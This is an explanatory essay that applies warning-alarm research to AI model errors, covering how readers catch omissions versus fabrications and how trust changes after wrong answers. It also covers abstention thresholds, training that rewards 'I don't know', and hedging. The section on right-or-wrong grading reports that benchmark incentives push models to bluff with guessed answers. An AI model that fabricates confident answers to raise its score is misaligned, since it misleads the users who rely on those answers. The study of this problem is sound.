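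Readers sometimes reported errors in sound explanations, and we can use this false alarm rate of 15.5% to convert the detection rates into a measure of sensitivity that allows for such reports. Sensitivity was about 0.75 for omissions, from *z*(39.4%) − *z*(15.5%), and about 1.44 for fabrications, from *z*(66.3%) − *z*(15.5%). Readers were therefore about half as sensitive to omissions as to fabrications.

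Some readers probably reported an error because they disagreed with the verdict. Readers flagged 4% of sound explanations when the verdict matched the benchmark's label and 27% when it did not. But they detected fabrications better than omissions in both cases. Sensitivity was about 1.3 for omissions and 1.8 for fabrications when the verdict matched the label, and about 0.6 and 1.4 when it did not.

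"High reliance" in the table means a score of at least 5 for either agreement or trust. Readers who missed an error and had high reliance were about twice as common for omissions as for fabrications, mostly because more readers missed omissions. Of the 60.6% who missed an omission, about 45% had high reliance, compared with about 39% of the 33.7% who missed a fabrication. By these figures, a missed omission left readers only slightly more favourable to the system than a missed fabrication did.

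An appendix to the paper gives different figures for the same measure. Missed omissions went with high reliance in 42% of trials with matching verdicts and 35% of the others, which cannot average to 27.5%. For fabrications, the figures are 9% and 12%. These figures imply a much larger gap between omissions and fabrications, which differences in detection would explain less well. In both versions, readers were more likely to miss an omission and still think well of the answer than to do the same with a fabrication.

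Readers' trust seems to depend more on whether they notice an error than on whether there is one. Across all the flawed explanations, including some with contradictions, readers who reported an error gave an average trust score of 1.99. Those who missed it gave an average of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. However, readers who distrust AI may be more likely both to report errors and to give low scores, so the comparison does not prove that noticing the error reduced trust.

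This experiment did not measure compliance or reliance as those terms are used for alarms, because participants did not judge the case without the AI's explanation and did not have to act on it. The researchers also asked participants directly whether there was an error. People who read an answer for their own purposes aren't asked this and would probably notice fewer errors. But some participants may have considered a missing step too obvious to mention, and an important fact missing from a medical summary might stand out more to a doctor who expected it.

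Warning people about omissions might help, although the evidence comes from AI judges. When the researchers gave a judge definitions of the error types instead of a general question, it found 79% of omissions, up from 31%, and still flagged 20% of sound explanations. Telling it to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but it then flagged half of the sound explanations. A test with people would have to count false alarms too, because a warning could make readers more suspicious of everything.

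### What people learn from wrong answers

A single explanation cannot show how trust changes with experience. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a short history with an assistant and then tested whether they still followed the assistant.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the company has since retired. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. On the first four of these questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer and was right about half the time.

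Students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the last question was one they had been unsure about. The second experiment was the same but gave no feedback. In a third, with 420 students, the last question was the one they had answered correctly with most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students who adopted the assistant's answer to the last question:

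| Conversations | Previously always right | Previously half right | Previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure students, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure students, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident students, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident students, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, the students clearly learned, but the assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of those who were unsure. Some would have changed their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate this share from each student's initial confidence, as a proportion from 0 to 1:

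Expected switching = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

For the unsure students in the first experiment, the formula gives an average of about 40%. Against this baseline, compliance was about 55 percentage points for the assistant that had always been right and 21 points for the one that had always been wrong. The estimate assumes that confidence predicts switching in this way. Asking some students the same question again without a conversation would have measured the baseline directly.

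The 61% figure also makes it look as if the students had learned less than they had. On the earlier questions where the assistant disagreed with them, its success rate fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations. It was higher on the last question, probably because the students had been much less sure of their answers.

In another respect, 61% is worse than it looks. An adviser that is always wrong about two-choice questions is as informative as one that is always right, because the user can choose the other answer. If students had treated the assistant's record purely as evidence, they would have moved away from its answer. However, four examples may not be enough to justify confidence that the assistant is always wrong, especially since the researchers told students only that it might not always be correct.

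Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much students followed it. Students in the second experiment rated the always-wrong assistant as making more errors than the always-right one, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale, but they followed both equally. A questionnaire alone would have made them seem more careful with the worse assistant.

The third experiment also tested a version without conversation, in which a single message gave an answer and no reasons. With feedback, confident students adopted the answer 25% of the time if the earlier messages had been right and 6% of the time if those messages had been wrong. They adopted it less often than after a conversation, but the effect of the assistant's record was not significantly smaller on the main measure. People may therefore learn how far to trust an assistant's statements much as they learn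 how far to trust a warning light, and the assistant's arguments may persuade them further.

A fourth experiment, with participants from the general public, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Among participants who received feedback, 90% adopted GPT-5's answer to the last question if it had always been right before, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the first disagreement, before participants had any record to judge by, 83% adopted GPT-5's answer and 50% adopted the human's. People seem to start with high trust in an AI and lose it when they learn of its errors.

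All the errors in these experiments were wrong statements, so the results concern compliance. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 also had instructions to argue for the errors, which ordinary assistants don't have. The results suggest that fabrications lower compliance, as long as users discover them soon enough to connect them with the assistant. Omissions may be harder to learn from, because users may never find out about them.

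Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used AI models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Some participants said they adjusted their trust to the task. One would rely on an assistant for everyday purchases but never for important questions on unfamiliar subjects.

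Another participant lost trust after seeing the survey's example of a hallucination, partly because of all the texts they had already asked an AI to summarise. Their doubt extended to the assistant's work in general, as we would expect if users have one general level of trust in an assistant. But this is only one comment, and the survey had no question about what people looked up before and after they encountered an error.

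### Good advice that users leave out

Low compliance does harm when the advice is right. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 practising generalist physicians in the United States, using medical cases from their NOHARM benchmark. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources but no AI, two with a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource, including AI. The researchers varied the order and scored the 606 plans against the list of rated actions.

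Physicians scored higher on average in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not. Some did not use AI when they were allowed to. The difference in scores between plans written with and without AI was larger than the difference between the conditions, but physicians who choose to use AI may differ from others in skill and may use it for different cases. The comparison between the assigned conditions is therefore better evidence that access to AI helped.

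The chat records contained many appropriate recommendations that did not appear in the physicians' plans. Adding everything the assistant had recommended would have raised the plans' scores above both their original scores and the assistant's. The physicians therefore had good ideas that the assistant had left out, so they did not treat its answers as complete.

These results do not give a compliance rate in the sense used here. If 60% of physicians order a blood test that an assistant recommends, compliance is high when only 20% would have ordered it unaided, but zero when 60% would have. The experiment could supply this comparison, because about two physicians handled each case under each condition. Researchers could count how often plans written without AI contained the actions that GPT-5.4 recommended to other physicians on the same case.

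A full account would also include the bad recommendations that physicians accepted. If physicians left out 40% of the assistant's good recommendations and 90% of its bad ones, they were choosing fairly well, but if they left out 40% of both, they were not distinguishing good advice from bad.

The same goes for the actions physicians added. They may have thought of an action before opening the chat, so its presence in the plan does not show that they checked the assistant for omissions. When physicians used the chat, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, so they usually did little follow-up. The number of messages did not predict the quality of their plans.

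Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) often accepted wrong advice. They saw a model's two candidate answers to each question. On a set of 122 low-confidence questions, they adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. They were much more accurate than people who worked unaided when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong.

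The form of the task may explain part of the contrast with the physicians. Someone choosing an answer from a short list can easily adopt the AI's suggestion, whereas a physician writing a plan has to copy or rephrase each recommendation and can leave one out with no effort. The physicians also had years of training to help them judge the advice. An organisation should therefore not assume that staff who accept an assistant's answers to simple questions will also use all its good suggestions in longer work.

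### How far the alarm findings apply to assistants

The best-supported parallel is that false statements lower compliance. Jones and colleagues found this effect in three experiments, but only when people received feedback, which users of an assistant often don't get.

There is little evidence on whether fabrications also lower reliance, which is the disputed half of the alarm asymmetry. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment trusted the system less after a fabrication than after an omission. This is compatible with a general loss of trust, but Park and colleagues asked about trust in the system's future judgements, not whether readers would search for missing information. Lower trust may not lead to more checking, because in Chancey and Handley's alarm experiment, trust did not explain why misses made people check more.

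The alarm findings predict that after omissions, people will check more but still accept what the assistant states. Agreement fell only slightly after an omission, from 4.21 to 4.00, which fits the prediction about acceptance. This support is weak because about 60% of readers did not report the omission and each person saw only one explanation. The physicians' additions to the assistant's advice do not test the prediction about checking, because Wu and colleagues did not compare assistants that omitted more with ones that omitted less.

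An earlier experiment on news headlines came closer to testing both responses. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) compared people who saw an AI's fact-checks with people who saw none. When the AI wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less, so they complied with a false alarm. When the AI was unsure about a false headline, people believed the headline more. Even an open statement of uncertainty may therefore invite something like reliance, with people taking the lack of a warning as reassurance. The experiment did not vary how often the AI made each kind of error, so it cannot show whether more frequent false alarms would have made people less willing to rely on the lack of a warning.

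The most important difference from alarms may be that users often do not notice an assistant's misses. If they never learn of the omissions, reliance could stay high however often the assistant leaves things out. This is an inference from how rarely readers detect omissions and how little people learn without feedback. The experiment with the fabricating and omitting assistants would test it directly.

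## Setting how readily an assistant should answer

Like a warning light, an assistant that can admit ignorance has a threshold, which is how confident it must be in an answer before giving it. A low threshold leads to more fabrications, while a high one makes the assistant abstain on questions it would have got right. Developers set the threshold through training and instructions, sometimes without meaning to. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on what users do with the answers.

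### The answer-or-abstain rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses some number of points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, choose the threshold *t* first and derive the penalty from it:

Penalty for a wrong answer = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

If the assistant's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

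*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is greater than *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), which happens when *p* is greater than *t*. The assistant should therefore answer only if its confidence is greater than *t*.

A threshold of 75% means a penalty of 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. These are the average scores for answering:

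| Confidence | Threshold 75%, penalty 3 | Threshold 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 80% | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

An assistant that is 80% sure should answer under the first rule and abstain under the second.

The calculation also works in the other direction, from costs to a threshold. If a right answer costs nothing, then

*t* = 1 − (cost of no answer ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

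The threshold is about 17% for the programmer, who loses 5 minutes without an answer and 6 minutes with a wrong one. It is about 92% for the paralegal, who loses 5 minutes without an answer and an hour with a wrong one, so no single setting suits them both. The net score on AA-Omniscience, which deducts one point for a wrong answer, implies a threshold of 50%.

The rule assumes that the assistant's confidence is accurate. An assistant that gives 95% confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time will answer the paralegal far too often.

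### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. The penalty for a wrong answer is then zero, and so is the threshold, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth more than an abstention. A model that has no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a random day, and no chance if it abstains. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it lacks the answer.

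Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still rank admitting ignorance below a fair answer that contains fabrications. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests teach them to bluff, and that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change this while the main tests reward guessing. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance whenever the search finds nothing useful.

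They propose adding penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the threshold in each question's instructions, as some school examinations do when they deduct marks for wrong answers. A model that adjusted to the stated threshold could then perform best at every threshold. Evaluators could test for this adjustment by asking the same questions at several thresholds and seeing whether wrong answers fall as the threshold rises.

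The argument about incentives is mathematically sound. It shows what a model that maximised its test score would do, but it doesn't measure how much of the fabrication in current assistants comes from optimising for benchmark scores.

### Training with credit for abstaining

Developers can also build the rule into training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a reward *r* that the researchers varied. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which is more than abstaining earns when *p* is greater than (1 + *r*) ÷ 2. The second column of the table gives this threshold, and the last two show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions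 after training.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The models behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Each question had four possible answers, so a blind guess was right 25% of the time. At a reward of −0.5, abstaining could never beat guessing, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, the threshold for answering was 65%, and Granite stopped answering altogether. It had been right less than half the time, so abstaining was the better choice unless it could identify the questions it was likely to get right.

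At 0.3, training clearly raised Qwen's threshold for answering, but there is no sign that it made Qwen better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Before training, and with no option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. Training removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed almost as many right ones. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, Qwen's score rose only from 35.0 to 37.7, while the untrained model scored 38.1 when it was simply given the option of "I don't know". With about 100 test questions, these differences mean little.

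Rewarding abstention also fails if the model almost never abstains to begin with. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases before training, so there was almost nothing to reward, and after training it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After this and further training, it abstained on 39% of problems. Its wrong answers fell from 50.4% to 26.0%, and its right answers from 49.6% to 35.0%.

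A somewhat earlier method, described in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), did better. It gave a response full reward if a checking model found nothing in it that contradicted documents from the web, and no reward otherwise. Since "I don't know" contradicts nothing, it received the same reward as a right answer. A separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model discouraged the trained model from abstaining every time. On two sets of short questions, the average share of wrong answers from Qwen3-8B fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the researchers told the trained model to guess anyway, it was about as accurate as before training, so it had kept its knowledge, and training had mainly changed which questions it chose to answer. In longer responses, it made nearly as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones, which looks like a gain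 in sensitivity as well as a higher threshold.

### Why no threshold removes both errors

A program that never fabricates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues give the example of one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". But it would abstain on most questions people want to ask. To avoid both fabrications and needless abstentions, an assistant must be able to identify which of its answers are wrong.

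Researchers often measure this ability with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose confidence was unrelated to whether it was right would score 0.5, and one that was always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones would score 1. In the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.71 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, and 0.85 to a d′ of about 1.5.

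A model's confidence can be well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, and still not separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but any confidence threshold would let through either all of its answers or none of them.

Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that answers 25% of questions wrongly. Raising its threshold for answering until only 5% of questions got a wrong answer also discarded 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and at 0.95 or more it was under 5%.

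The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. For 1,000 questions, the results are therefore:

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 750 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| AUROC 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 390 | 200 | 12% |
| AUROC 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 210 | 200 | 8% |
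| AUROC 0.95 | over 712 | 50 | under 38 | 200 | under 7% |

With an AUROC of 0.71, the model withholds nearly two right answers for every wrong one it avoids, and about one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong. If 95% of the given answers had to be right, the model would give only about 20 of the 750 right answers, based on the confidence curves that Yona and colleagues used.

The simulation probably understates what the newest models can do, because its AUROC values came from older models such as GPT-4. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 59% of AA-Omniscience's questions correctly and only 5% wrongly. If its confidence were as uninformative as in the simulation, it would have to be able to answer well over 80% of the questions correctly to get this result, and no model has scored above 68% on that test.

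Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate truth from error perfectly. They acknowledge the view that models contain better information about their own errors than current methods can extract. Either way, they recommend that anyone who claims to have reduced hallucinations should show that the model gives more right answers at the same error rate, because otherwise the developer may only have raised the threshold for answering.

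### Hedging and graded alarms

An assistant that isn't sure can also give the answer and state its doubt. Yona and colleagues argue for this using the example of answers in which a model has 60% confidence. If that confidence is calibrated, abstaining on 100 such answers avoids 40 errors but also withholds 60 right answers. Hedging gives the user those 60 right answers, along with a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong.

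Suppose that, on the 1,000 questions, the model with an AUROC of 0.71 plainly states the 410 answers it would have given under the high threshold and hedges the other 590. The plain answers are right 88% of the time and the hedged ones 66%. The programmer, whose threshold is 17%, should try even the hedged answers, while the paralegal, whose threshold is 92%, should look up even the plain ones. Hedging lets people with different stakes apply different thresholds to the same answers, although it doesn't make the model any better at recognising its errors.

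If the model hedged all 1,000 answers instead, the user would know only that 75% of them were right, not which ones. Yona and colleagues therefore ask for "faithful" uncertainty, in which the wording of each answer matches the model's own confidence in it. They measure that confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers agree with the first. A second model then estimates how likely the answer would seem to a reader, based only on its wording. If 60% of the repeated answers agree with the first but its wording suggests certainty, the wording overstates the model's confidence by 40 percentage points.

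Yona and colleagues argue that closing this gap should be easier than eliminating errors, because the model needs to match its words only to its own tendencies, not to the outside world. But current models do this badly, typically scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the confidence. Training could also teach a model to imitate caution, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person. And a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would be perfectly faithful if it stated that answer without hedging.

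Users might also misread the hedges, as people seem to have done with the AI's doubts about false headlines in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment.

Alarm researchers have tested a similar idea, the graded alarm, for decades. A graded alarm has several levels, such as red for a probable fault and yellow for a possible one. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, asked 44 students to look after a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. A system checked 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty, and gave 68 alerts. The students could not check the containers themselves and had to decide whether to repair each one. Before the main trials, the researchers told them how often each kind of alert was right.

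| System | Alert | Share right (PPV) | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The students used the grades sensibly, and with both graded systems they repaired fewer sound containers. But they did not miss significantly fewer faulty ones, because many of the yellow alerts they ignored were genuine. An assistant's hedges could similarly help users avoid more fabrications but also lead them to dismiss true answers that came with a "probably".

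Other results are mixed. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) lists several experiments in which people did better with graded cues and two in which they did not. In the paper's own experiments, people judged whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They did about equally well whether or not the aid also reported the strength of its evidence, and in both cases they fell far short of the best possible use of its advice. Wickens and Colcombe also found three-level traffic alerts no better than two-level ones. Grades seem to help most when an ordinary alarm would be wrong so often that people start to ignore it. If so, an assistant's hedges should be more useful on hard questions than on easy ones.

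### The best threshold for the assistant and user together

So far the best threshold has been the one that gives the assistant the highest score. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that choosing an alarm's threshold by the alarm's score alone will generally not get the best result from the alarm and its user together. They treated the two as a pair of detectors that see partly overlapping evidence. The person examines the evidence after an alert and makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on how the person responds to alerts as well as on how good the alerts are. They concluded that designers could achieve large gains by considering the operator's workload when setting the threshold.

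Whether to lower or raise the alarm's threshold depends on the user. Someone with time to check every alert can filter out false alarms but may never look at a fault that the alarm misses, which favours a lower threshold. Someone too busy to check may start ignoring alerts, which favours a higher one. The students in the chemical plant experiment could not check alerts. The ordinary alarm detected about 29 of the 30 faults, but because the students acted on only 38 of its 68 alerts, they would have dealt with about 16 of the faults. They would have dealt with more using a stricter alarm that detected only 20 faults, if they had acted on every alert.

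Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this possibility by comparing graded alarms with two ordinary alarms, one with a low threshold and the other with a high threshold. The high-threshold alarm missed more faults by itself, yet people using it missed the fewest faults overall. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots, however, did better with the lower of two thresholds, so a higher threshold isn't always better.

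The same can happen with an assistant whose fabrications make users reject its true answers. The next table shows four settings for one assistant answering 1,000 questions. The counts roughly follow the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71, and the acceptance rates are invented. An accepted right answer earns 1 point, an accepted wrong answer loses 1, and everything else earns 0.

| Setting | Right / wrong / withheld | Score if users accept every answer | Share of answers that wary users accept | Score with wary users | Score if users catch 80% of wrong answers |
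|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 750 / 250 / 0 | 500 | 50% | 250 | **700** |
| Eager | 720 / 200 / 80 | **520** | 60% | 312 | 680 |
| Moderate | 600 / 125 / 275 | 475 | 80% | **380** | 575 |
| Cautious | 360 / 50 / 590 | 310 | 90% | 279 | 350 |

The eager setting is best when the assistant is judged alone. Wary users can't tell which answers are wrong, so they reject true and false ones at the same rate. The moderate setting is best for them, even though the assistant gives 120 fewer right answers. For users who can catch most errors, such as programmers who test each suggestion, the assistant should answer everything, as long as checking takes little effort.

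How far the best threshold moves depends on how strongly users react. The moderate setting beats the eager one only if users accept at least 9.5% more of its answers, for example 66% instead of 60%. In Schuler's pooled alarm studies, the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about 0.74 points for each point of PPV. The moderate setting's answers are right 83% of the time, compared with 78% for the eager one. If users responded to answers the same way, acceptance would rise by only three or four points, and the eager setting would remain the better choice. A developer can't settle this without measuring what users accept. If users never discover the fabrications, they have no reason to become wary, so caution won't reduce the harm.

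The example also assumes that users add little judgement of their own. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a person and a simple yes-or-no aid can achieve together if the person weighs the aid's output perfectly. These are the highest possible values of their joint d′:

| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best joint d′ |
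|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 |

Combining a person's judgment with an aid's advice helps most when the two are about equally good. When one is much better, adding the other helps very little, and small mistakes in weighing the advice can make the pair worse than the better one alone. This happens when a person trusts a weak aid too much or often overrules a strong one. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones.

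Whether people wrongly accept or wrongly reject advice may depend on when they see it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. When students saw the aid's verdict first, they erred in 27% of the cases where it was wrong and in 13% of those where it was right, so they followed bad advice more often than they rejected good advice. When students decided before seeing the verdict, most later chose to be paid for their own decisions instead of the aid's, including 81% of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate.

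*The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users who choose the threshold themselves often can't identify the best setting, partly because the information they would need is hard to collect. A paralegal knows that a wrong deadline wastes an hour, but not how many wrong deadlines a given setting would produce. It would be more practical to ask users how much harm an error does and have the software calculate the threshold.

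### Signs of a bad setting

Users who ignore many answers, including right ones, may have seen too many fabrications, which suggests that the assistant's threshold for answering is too low. But the students who preferred their own judgement to a better aid show that people also ignore good advice. To find out which explanation applies, a developer can raise the threshold for some users and see whether they accept a larger share of the right answers. If they don't, the higher threshold is withholding answers without making users more willing to accept the right ones.

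Users who recheck everything get little benefit from the assistant, even if its answers are usually right. Rechecking makes sense for the paralegal unless more than 92% of the answers are right. If users recheck answers to trivial questions as carefully as answers to important ones, they probably can't tell which answers to doubt. Hedges that track the assistant's confidence may then help more than a new threshold.

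Users may stop checking because they have learned that the answers are reliable or because they haven't noticed the errors. The rate of checking is the same in both cases, so the developer has to verify a sample of the answers that users accepted. If many are wrong, the threshold for answering is too low for people who don't check, even if they are satisfied.

When the threshold is too high, users retry or leave more often after the assistant declines. Retrying can also get them a guess that the threshold was meant to prevent. Suppose an assistant that doesn't know an answer abstains 80% of the time and guesses the other 20%. Someone who asks three times has a 49% chance of getting a guess (1 − 0.8³), and may take it for something the assistant knew. Developers should record retries after abstentions separately from retries after safety refusals, because a different threshold controls each.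 They should also check whether the answers users get by retrying are right. If most are right, the assistant was abstaining too readily, but if most are wrong, lowering the threshold would only give users the same fabrications sooner.
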